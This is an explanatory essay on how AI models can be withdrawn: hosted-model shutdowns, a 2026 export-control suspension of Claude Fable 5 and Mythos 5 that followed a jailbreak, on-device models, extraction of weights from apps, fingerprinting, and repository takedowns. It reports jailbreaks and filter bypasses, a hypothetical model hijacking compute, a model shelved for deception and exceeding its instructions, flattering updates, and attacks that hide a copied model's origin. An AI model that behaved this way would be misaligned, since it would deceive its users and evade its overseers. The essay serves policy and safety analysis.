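Researchers have measured how long extensions stay in stores more often than how long they stay in browsers. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), a study by Google staff, reported that the company had detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. By contrast, *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that for extensions that broke the Chrome store's rules, the median time from the release of the offending version to its removal was 581 days. At most 13% were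 removed within a month.

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. The Google study covered malicious extensions, many of which the company caught almost as soon as they appeared. The 2024 study covered many kinds of violations, including some that posed little danger, and measured removal time from the version's release rather than from when Google discovered the problem. Even when a company removes most malware quickly, many people can still be harmed, because the few programs it misses have time to spread. In the Google study, fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million users.

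Malicious extensions removed from one store can remain available in another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, looked for extensions that Google had removed for malware and that had close counterparts in Microsoft's Edge store. They compared the code of the two versions and inspected suspicious matches by hand. They found eleven malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users in total, that had stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. One, advertised as a private screen recorder, copied users' Facebook cookies and sent them to an outside server every two days.

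In December 2025, the researchers reported seven extensions that were still available and malicious. Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day, so for those five at least, the long delay came from a failure to notice the problem. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images*, reported that Microsoft had also removed 119 extensions that people had downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021.

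Takedowns are not always final. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 104 extensions that returned to the Chrome store after Google had removed them. Google had recorded malware as a reason for removing each one, though it changed the recorded reason for some of them over time. Some of the extensions may have been cleaned up or wrongly flagged, so their return does not necessarily mean that removal failed.

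### What Google's yearly figures count

Google is best placed to measure how well remote removal works on Android, but its public statistics mostly cover other things, such as scanning and blocked installations. On 19 February 2026, Google reported that Play Protect was scanning more than 350 billion apps a day (Google 2026). In 2025, Play Protect identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, and either warned users or blocked the app. A fraud protection feature covering 2.8 billion devices also blocked 266 million risky installation attempts that year, involving 872,000 different apps.

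These numbers measure the enormous scale of Google's operation, but not how often removal succeeds. The number of scans rises when people own more phones or install more apps, even if none of the apps are harmful. The 266 million blocked attempts were installations prevented rather than apps removed, and one person may account for several of them. The 27 million figure counts distinct apps, not the phones that had them. It also combines blocks, which take effect immediately, with warnings, which the Norton data suggest people often ignore for weeks.

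Google reports that it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from being published on Google Play in 2025, but these apps were stopped before release, so the figure doesn't measure remote removal. A measure of remote removal would take all the phones that had a harmful app when Google identified it and give the share that were free of it a day, a week and a month later. Google could probably calculate this for many phones, since they contact its servers when a daily scan finds something suspicious, but its yearly report doesn't include this figure.

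## Withdrawing a model that runs on the provider's servers

A provider that runs an AI model on its own servers withdraws it by refusing requests for it. Users never receive the weights, so the provider has no copies to remove from their devices. To remove an app, Google has to reach every phone that holds a copy, and outsiders cannot tell how many it misses.

Each request from a customer's program includes the name of a model. For Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, the name is "claude-fable-5-2", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. To withdraw a model, the provider sets its servers to reject requests for it or pass them to another model. Nothing has to change on the user's device, so the withdrawal applies equally to people who never install updates and people who would rather keep the model.

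When a model runs on the provider's servers, four of the five conditions for remote removal hold almost automatically. The provider controls the program that runs the model, knows which model it is, can send its own servers a command, and usually has the only copy of the weights. The fifth condition, that the device's owner gains from the removal, matters much less because the provider controls the hardware, so customers who object can't prevent the removal by disconnecting a device.

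Withdrawal is slightly more complicated when cloud companies also offer the model. Customers can get Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic describes part of the Google service as "Google managed", which suggests that Google operates some of the servers. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to require any partner that has the weights to comply with withdrawal decisions. The provider would then have to instruct only a few large companies, which is far easier than reaching millions of devices.

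### From blocking one user to shutting down a model

O'Brien and colleagues call the measures open to a provider "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups:

| Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people, or serve only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Limits on capability | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, stop customers from training it further |
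| Limits on use | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from outside tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy the weights, or bar its return until an independent review approves it |

A provider can combine these restrictions. For example, outside auditors could keep the right to train a model further while everyone else loses it. The best choice depends on the danger. An output filter suits a model that might describe a dangerous virus, because a single answer could do great harm. A cap on requests suits mass-produced misinformation, where the harm grows with the volume.

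The technical part of a shutdown can be quick, so the delay comes mostly from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers write down beforehand which measure to take for each sign of danger, and who may order it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model with internet access hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. When the share of unsatisfactory answers passes 3%, the system automatically cuts off all but essential customers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the team consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team discovers only later that the model itself was responsible.

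An automatic trigger acts fastest, but one that is too sensitive will cut customers off over false alarms. The report proposes a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

All of these measures require control over access, so O'Brien and colleagues leave out open models. When OpenAI delayed an open model, Samaa TV quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

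Open models can still force the withdrawal of a hosted one. In another of the report's invented cases, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on a rival company's hosted model. The rival cannot fix the filters fast enough, and its model starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for making rabies airborne. Since nobody can withdraw the leaked model, the rival takes its own offline.

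### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

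Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

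By 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived, Fortune (2026) had reported the cut-off. Google's deletion of DroidDream had taken days. Anthropic's action was faster but broader than the government had ordered. The order was to limit users, the mildest of the five types of measure, but Anthropic lacked the means to do that, so the result was a complete shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that a provider may struggle to identify people who use its model through another company's application, and that restricting them may require identity checks and data-sharing.

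#### The government's reason

The letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. It also relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate legal dispute concerns whether answering a foreigner's request over the internet counts as an "export".

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another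 part of the department, as the body that makes such assessments. The administration also held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the jailbreaking concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government had some grounds for worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had also said publicly that it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

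#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that it had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It argued that this did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

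Over the following weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

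These tests are the best public evidence on the central disagreement about how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. According to Anthropic's results, it added very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, and a test of one technique cannot rule out a more serious one. In the testimony that S&P Global describes, Kessler offered no technical findings to counter Anthropic's results.

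#### How the models came back

Access returned in stages, each with milder restrictions than the shutdown. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

The more dangerous product therefore came back first. An approved list is practical for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic knows by name, but hardly practical for a product open to the public.

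The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. These included giving government testers earlier access to powerful new models and telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

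Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic restored its own services first and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's would follow as quickly as possible. Stopping the model had taken hours, but agreeing on a remedy for one jailbreak had taken more than two weeks. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Companies and governments could then use the same measures when they debate whether to shut down a model.

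### When the company decides for itself

Companies have also withdrawn hosted models without being ordered to. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early cases. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

A provider can make a withdrawal less disruptive by going back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model flatter users. People could still use the service with the earlier version. A rollback only helps if the older version doesn't have the same fault. GPT-4o drew criticism again for affirming users too strongly before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in 2026, as Analytics Insight reports.

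OpenAI had never released GPT-6.1 Astra when it dropped the model in September 2026, so the case only resembles a withdrawal. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not go ahead with the launch planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes these findings to internal tests. GPT-6 Astra is a different model, which OpenAI released on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

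Strictly speaking, then, OpenAI cancelled a launch rather than withdrawing a model, and a company gives up much less by cancelling. OpenAI lost a product it had been preparing, but no outside customer's software stopped working.

### Customers who depended on the model

Anthropic cut off Fable 5 when it was as new as Galactica had been at its withdrawal, but the effects were wider. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the government's order. Axios wrote that the cut-off had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who noted that many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Since Mythos 5 was three days old, that reliance had presumably begun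 with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. A customer that has come to depend on a series of models can therefore depend on a new one from the day it comes out.

Anthropic's customers could still use the company's other models, including Opus 4.8, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. O'Brien and colleagues want providers and customers to agree on such fallbacks in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A product can still break, for instance if it sends the model long documents and the replacement can only handle shorter ones.

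A provider whose contracts promise a minimum level of availability may also feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts include an exception for emergencies and clear terms about refunds. They also recommend that providers tell safety-critical customers first.

Some customers do not want the provider to have this power over them. On 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic, the US administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, telling the security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable an AI system their staff depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic disable such systems for allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged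 overnight". That fear makes open weights more appealing to governments.

Private users can be attached to a model too. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Analytics Insight reports that some users had formed strong emotional connections with the chatbot.

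### The weights and answers that remain

Refusing requests leaves the model's weights intact. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 a day after the government lifted the controls because it still had the weights. This makes a mistaken withdrawal easy to reverse, which is a good reason to prefer refusing requests to deletion when the case for withdrawal is doubtful. But as long as the weights exist, the company's staff may be able to run the model and a thief could copy it. The June letter went further than an ordinary shutdown because it also restricted access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. To rule out further use, a provider would have to destroy every copy of the weights, including backups and copies held by partners.

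A provider also cannot recall the answers its model has already given. O'Brien and colleagues consider a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely. Closing the user's account or shutting the model down may prevent another such case, but it cannot take back the design, just as removing DroidDream could not take back the data it had already sent.

### Distillation

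Someone can also use a model's answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and it involves sending the original model a very large number of questions but doesn't require access to its weights. The new model learns to respond as the original did, at least to the kinds of questions used in training.

If the original provider shuts its model down, a model distilled from it keeps running, because the distilled model has its own weights on someone else's hardware. The provider would also struggle to prove where the distilled model came from. The two models' files need not have the same size or structure, so a hash or a direct comparison of the weights would not reveal the connection. A distilled model is therefore harder to recognise than a quantised one, which is made from the provider's own file.

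Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned about distillation, in which foreign laboratories such as the Chinese company DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities by systematically questioning them. The essay predicts that the Commerce Department will cite this risk in court to argue that giving access to a model is equivalent to handing over the technology. It questions that argument by comparing distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but difficult and inefficient, and export rules do not treat it as a transfer of the source code.

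Anthropic's warnings make it unsafe to assume that a hosted model's capabilities disappear when its provider stops serving it. The warnings are accusations by a competitor, however, and do not establish how much of a rival model's ability came from answers from Anthropic's models. How much of a withdrawn model's capability survives probably depends on how long the model was available and how many questions people could ask it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, which left little time to collect answers. People would have far more opportunity with a model that had been on sale for a year.

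The milder measures on O'Brien and colleagues' list are more useful here than a late shutdown. A cap on requests slows down a developer who is collecting answers to train a new model, although someone with many accounts can get around a per-account cap. Blocking those accounts helps if the provider notices the pattern in time. Output filters may also keep the most dangerous material out of the new model's training data.

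## Models that a platform installs on the user's device

Google, Apple and Microsoft now deliver language models to phones, browsers and laptops along with their other software. The weights are stored on the user's device, so the models work offline and the company can't withdraw them by refusing requests at a server. But the company also controls the program that stores, updates and deletes the weights. These models are the closest match among AI models to the apps that Google can delete from a phone.

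### Gemini Nano on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's small language model for personal devices. On Android phones it runs inside AICore, a system service that, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, distributes the model and keeps it up to date. An app that needs a summary or a corrected message sends a request to AICore and receives text back. The app's developer doesn't supply the weights or manage the download. AICore also applies safety filters to the model's inputs and outputs.

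One copy therefore serves many apps, and all of them would lose the model if AICore deleted it. Google already offers developers a fallback, a "hybrid" service that sends a request to a larger Gemini model in the cloud when Gemini Nano is unavailable on the phone. Google presents this mainly as a way to support phones that can't run the model, but it would also make a withdrawal less disruptive, at least for people who are online and willing to send their text to a server.

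AICore has no direct internet access. A separate open-source program, Private Compute Services, handles its downloads. Google designed this arrangement for privacy, and it also lets outsiders inspect the code that downloads new models.

When a model is updated, the phone keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the phone can then revert instantly if the new version fails, without downloading gigabytes again. This is an on-device counterpart to OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, but it works only while the phone still has the old version. If a fault were discovered after a week, Google would have to send every phone a replacement or leave it without a model. If the older version were the dangerous one, Google would also have to delete the spare copy to withdraw it fully.

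### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser manages its own copy of Gemini Nano on laptops and desktops. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser downloads the model. The download normally starts when a website first calls one of Chrome's AI functions, such as text summarisation. Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the computer's speed, then downloads a version with about 4 billion parameters, a smaller one with about 2 billion, or nothing if the hardware is too weak. If the user closes the browser during the download, it resumes when they reopen Chrome within 30 days.

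Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time it starts. If it finds one, it downloads the whole model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would be slow. The old version keeps working during the download. Chrome then switches to the new one without a pause, although a request running at that moment may fail.

Google lists several reasons for which Chrome deletes the model:

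- Free disk space falls below a threshold.
- An employer's policy disables the feature.
- The computer or its user has not met the other eligibility criteria for 30 days. These may include how much anyone uses the AI functions.

Chrome can already delete a multi-gigabyte model without asking the device's owner, even while the model is answering a request, and Google warns web developers to expect this. Chrome does not download the model again automatically, but a website can trigger a new download by calling one of the functions. The listed reasons for deletion concern storage, policy and eligibility, and do not include a safety recall by Google.

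Many owners did not know they had the model. In 2026 some complained that Chrome had downloaded it, a file of about 4 GB, without telling them. Google replied in a statement to 9to5Google (2026) that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports security features such as scam detection, and that in February it had begun rolling out a setting to turn the model off and remove it. If people only deleted the file, Chrome would download it again, according to BGR's *Google Chrome Just Silently Installed A 4GB AI Model On Your Device*.

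Someone who never asked for a model is unlikely to object to its removal, and may welcome having the disk space back. Removal would instead hurt people who rely on a feature built on the model. For example, withdrawing Gemini Nano from Chrome could disable scam detection, so Google would have to weigh the model's danger against that of the scams.

### When Google's server stops offering a model

Chrome also uses much smaller models for its own purposes. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an engineering article from Island, which makes a browser for businesses, counts about 70 entries in the list of tasks these models can serve, although some entries are simple rules. The article reports finding 13 entries on the writer's own computer. One of the models, at only 31 KB, predicts whether a person will accept a website's request to send notifications.

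For this group of small models, the public code contains a working method of remote removal. The code comes from Chromium (2019), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, and it works as follows:

1. At intervals, Chrome sends Google's server a list of the tasks for which it needs a model, with the version of any model it already has.
2. If a newer version exists, the reply contains an address for the download.
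3. If Chrome's copy is current, the reply mentions the model but contains no file.
4. If the reply leaves the model out altogether, Chrome deletes its copy and notifies the features that used it.

Google can therefore remove the model by no longer offering it, without sending a delete command. Each browser removes its copy after its next successful check. In an automated Chromium test of this sequence, a simulated server supplies a model and then sends a reply without it. The test passes only if Chrome records that it removed the model because the reply left it out.

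Chrome treats an empty answer from the server differently from no answer. If the request fails, Chrome keeps the models it has, so a broken server can't delete them from every computer. A computer that never reaches the server therefore keeps its models indefinitely. Chrome also skips the check if component updates are turned off, so an owner could keep a small model by changing a setting, much as an Android owner can switch off Play Protect.

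An older version of the code partly addressed the offline problem with expiry dates. Chromium (2021) lists two reasons for removal that involve expiry: the model had expired, or Chrome found it to be expired when loading it. The device deletes the model unless somebody renews it, so removal does not depend on reaching the device. However, a harmless model also stops working on a computer that has been offline too long.

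The public code doesn't show that the same method applies to the weights of Gemini Nano, which Chrome stores separately. The method may still affect some of Gemini Nano's functions. Island's engineer found that Chrome receives the model's instructions for summarising a page as a separate file, through the system that manages the small models. Google could probably disable the summary function remotely by no longer offering that file, though the 4 GB of weights would stay on the disk.

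No company appears to have used any of these methods to withdraw a built-in model because it was dangerous. There is therefore no case like DroidDream from which to judge how quickly or completely these methods would work on millions of devices.

### Apple and Microsoft

Apple builds its language model into the operating system. Its Foundation Models framework, which it introduced at its 2025 developers' conference (Apple, 2025), lets other companies' apps use the model directly. Charlton (2026), in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, reports that Apple developed its newest models with Google and runs them both on devices and on its own servers. A company that helped build a model may therefore not be the one that can remove it. If Google found a fault in the shared technology, it would presumably have to ask Apple to deal with it on iPhones.

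The model changes when a person updates to version 27 of the operating system, and Apple advises developers to test their apps against the new model. The update has a larger effect on some apps that use adapters, small sets of additional weights that Apple had let developers train to teach the built-in model a special task. An adapter takes about 160 MB and works with only one version of the model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* now states that its last toolkit for making adapters is incompatible with version 27 and later. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether a new toolkit was coming and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27.

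This is the nearest thing to a real withdrawal among these platforms. Developers had put effort and data into their own adapter weights, which became useless on any device whose owner installed the new system. Apple did not have to find or delete any files, because an adapter does nothing without the model it was made for. Apple evidently made the change for product reasons, not safety. An owner who forgoes the new system and stays on version 26 can presumably keep using an adapter.

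Microsoft's built-in language model, Phi Silica, runs on Copilot+ PCs, Windows laptops with a processor for AI work. Other programs call it through Windows, and Microsoft delivers new versions automatically through Windows Update. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counts 62 entries for Phi Silica in Microsoft's list of releases, so Microsoft sends these updates often.

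The owner has much less power to remove the model. Notebookcheck found that owners could delete only one of the nine AI components on these laptops, the image generator, and only since 28 July 2026. The language model, Phi Silica, is part of Windows. Owners can block individual apps from using the local models, but there is no documented way to uninstall Phi Silica. Notebookcheck also found no statement from Microsoft on whether a deleted component might return with a later update.

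| Platform | Program that manages the weights | How other programs use the model | How a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | AICore, a system service | Requests to AICore | AICore updates it in the background |
| Chrome | The browser | Functions that websites can call | Chrome checks at each start |
| Apple devices | The operating system | Foundation Models framework | With a new version of the system |
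| Copilot+ PCs | Windows | Windows AI functions | Automatically, through Windows Update |

All four platforms already meet most of the five conditions for remote removal. The platform owner has a privileged program on the device, knows exactly which file it installed, and has a channel that it uses regularly. It has less control over other ways to run the model. Island's engineer found Chrome's copy of the weights in an ordinary folder, in a file called weights.bin, which anyone can copy to another disk before Chrome deletes it. Running the copy elsewhere takes some skill, because part of the program that Chrome uses for Gemini Nano is not public. But Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* presents an open-source runner designed for models like Gemini Nano, so this obstacle is probably not large.

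A substitute for a withdrawn model may also be freely available. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and, according to 9to5Google, has promised that code written for Gemma 4 will work on phones with Gemini Nano 4. Li (2026) noted in August, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, that the first of these phones had appeared. A developer who lost access to Gemini Nano 4 could put a Gemma model into the app instead. This would defeat the withdrawal only if the Gemma model had the same fault.

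### Apps that carry their own weights

Many apps use their own models instead of the platform's for tasks such as reading text in photos or recognising faces. The weights may be included in the app's installation file, or the app may download them when it first starts. Either way, they are normally stored in the app's private storage, which the phone clears when the app is uninstalled. Google could therefore remove such a model with the command it uses to remove malware, if it knew which apps contained the model. A popular open-weight model might be in hundreds of apps from different developers, and Google would have to find each one.

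A copy of a model survives remote removal if someone has already extracted the weights from the app. An Android installation file is a kind of zip archive, so extracting an unprotected model takes little more than opening the file. Sun et al. collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores for *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021) and identified 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all.

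Encryption gives a model limited protection, because a phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and the weights are then readable in memory. Sun and colleagues ran apps that protected their models and extracted the decrypted models from 66% of the apps, using techniques they called unsophisticated.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues later automated the job. Their tool, described in *DeMistify* (2024), locates a model within an app, identifies which parts of the app prepare its input and read its output, and writes a script that lets someone else use the model for their own purposes. It succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps from Google Play, or about 83%. The two studies show that apps often protect model weights too poorly for a provider to rely on withdrawing them later. They don't show how often people steal models in practice. Because they chose their apps differently and counted different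 things, they also don't show that protection got worse between 2021 and 2024.

For most of these models, the leak hardly matters to safety. A stolen text reader, for example, is a commercial loss for its developer. A leak would matter more for a capable language model, and phones have been gaining the memory to run one.

### Weights that the owner chose

A model is hardest to withdraw from a personal device when the user chose the weights and runs them in a general-purpose program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Both programs are free and let people download open-weight models and run them on a laptop. Apple or Microsoft could block the program as malware, but that would also stop every harmless model the user runs with it, and the user could switch to another program. To stop the use of one model, the platform owner would have to recognise that model's weights.

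A scanner can easily recognize an unaltered model file. Ollama names each weights file after its SHA-256 hash, so a scanner could compare the names in one folder with a list of banned models without opening any files. Where files aren't named this way, it would have to read the data. Reading the 605 GB version of Mistral Large 4 from an external drive at 150 megabytes per second would take more than an hour, but the scanner could read the short header first and continue only if the description there seemed suspicious.

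Evasion is just as easy, since any change to the file changes its hash. A scanner could hash only the weights, so that editing the model's name in the header would have no effect. But quantising the model or fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples) would still defeat the check. People do both for ordinary reasons and publish the results, so a widely used model soon exists in many versions.

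A list of hashes would still match many copies, because most people who run a model at home download one of a few popular files and never change it.

### Recognising a changed model

Model fingerprinting is an attempt to recognise a model after such changes. One approach compares the weights. Training begins from random weights, so two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still closely resemble those of the original.

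*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models resemble each other more than chance would explain. The units inside a layer of a model have no natural order, and training could equally well have produced them in any other order. The researchers make many copies of one model with the units reordered and measure how closely each copy matches the second model. If the original order matches far better than the shuffled ones, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the method correctly identified every related pair, including those with models that had undergone extensive further training.

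Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by reordering the units, with matching changes elsewhere. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but destroys the resemblance that the test measures. Zhu and colleagues developed another test that first matches units between the two models by comparing how they respond to the same text. It works despite deliberate reordering and some changes of structure, but it requires more calculation and lacks the simpler test's exact statistical guarantee.

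Other fingerprints rely on behaviour. The provider trains the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, or finds questions that it already answers in an unusual way. An investigator can then identify the model by asking these questions, without seeing its weights. But a scanner on a laptop would have to load and run the model, which is far slower than checking a file.

The reported accuracy of these methods comes mostly from tests in which nobody tried to conceal a model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that someone running a copied model could use to hide where it came from, each designed around the weaknesses of a particular method. The attacks completely bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprints while keeping the model useful. This result concerns identifying a model through its answers,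 so it doesn't refute the comparison of weights, but it is a reason to discount accuracy figures for any fingerprint that has not faced a deliberate attack.

Even a perfect fingerprint would provide less information than a malware scanner does, because it would show where a model came from but not whether the copy is still dangerous. Someone may have fine-tuned the copy specifically to remove the fault. A ban on all descendants of a model would also cover these repaired versions, while a model distilled from the banned one could keep the fault and escape the ban.

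### The objection to scanning people's files

A scanner that looked for banned weights would examine files on people's own computers. In August 2021 Apple announced a similar check for photographs. iPhones would compare pictures on their way to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The check used NeuralHash, a type of hash designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Apple would learn about an account only after roughly 30 matches, and an employee would review them before the company reported anyone.

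Critics objected to Apple's scanning system itself rather than to the search for the material it was meant to find. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that a system that can search private devices for one kind of content can search for another if somebody changes the list, and that governments would press for such changes. Apple promised to refuse these demands. The technology also proved fragile. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted the NeuralHash model from an existing version of the iPhone's software, and others used it to construct different pictures with the same hash. Apple responded that this was not the final version and that a further check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

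The usual reply is that people already accept scanning, such as the daily Play Protect checks that Google runs on Android apps. The list of banned weights could be public, so anyone could see what the scanner checks for. A match would also reveal less than a private photograph would, because thousands of other people have downloaded the same file.

The reply partly answers the charge that scanning is always an invasion, but a search for banned models would differ from malware scanning in two ways. Play Protect examines apps, whereas model weights are data that could be in any folder, so a search for them would have to cover much more of the device. And people who want to keep a model, unlike the owners of infected phones, would have good reason to turn the scanner off, so the platform owner would have to accept that or make scanning compulsory.

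The search would go further than Apple's plan because it would cover model weights that stay on a laptop. Apple proposed to check only photos being uploaded to its servers, and people could avoid the check by not using iCloud Photos. A scanner that deleted or blocked a match without reporting it would be less intrusive than one that informed the authorities, but it would still give whoever controls the list a say over which files people may keep on their own machines. Apple gave up its narrower search even though it targeted material that is illegal to possess almost everywhere, whereas an AI model that its provider regrets releasing is usually legal to own.

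## Taking down downloadable weights, and the copies that remain

People who run an open-weight model at home usually get the file from a public repository such as Hugging Face. The provider can remove its own file, and the repository's operator can remove files that anyone else has uploaded. Either removal only delists the file, so downloaded copies keep working.

### What a repository controls

Hugging Face hosts models on pages that their uploaders manage. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company's policy allows it to remove or disable content and suspend accounts. Deleting a model ends downloads from that page. Disabling a page is milder. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face employee no-mad told the owners of one page that the company had flagged it after a private report, but that they could still edit it and it would come back once they removed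 the offending material or added guardrails.

A model can also be gated, so that people must accept conditions before downloading it. This deters some people and can give the uploader a list of accounts to warn if a fault turns up later, but anyone who accepts the conditions can still share the file. Hugging Face can block further uploads from an account by suspending it. It could also check the hash of each new file against those of models it has removed, though this would catch only exact copies.

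Anyone can report a model. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion, which gives the uploader a chance to answer. The discussion also alerts others who want the model that they should download it soon.

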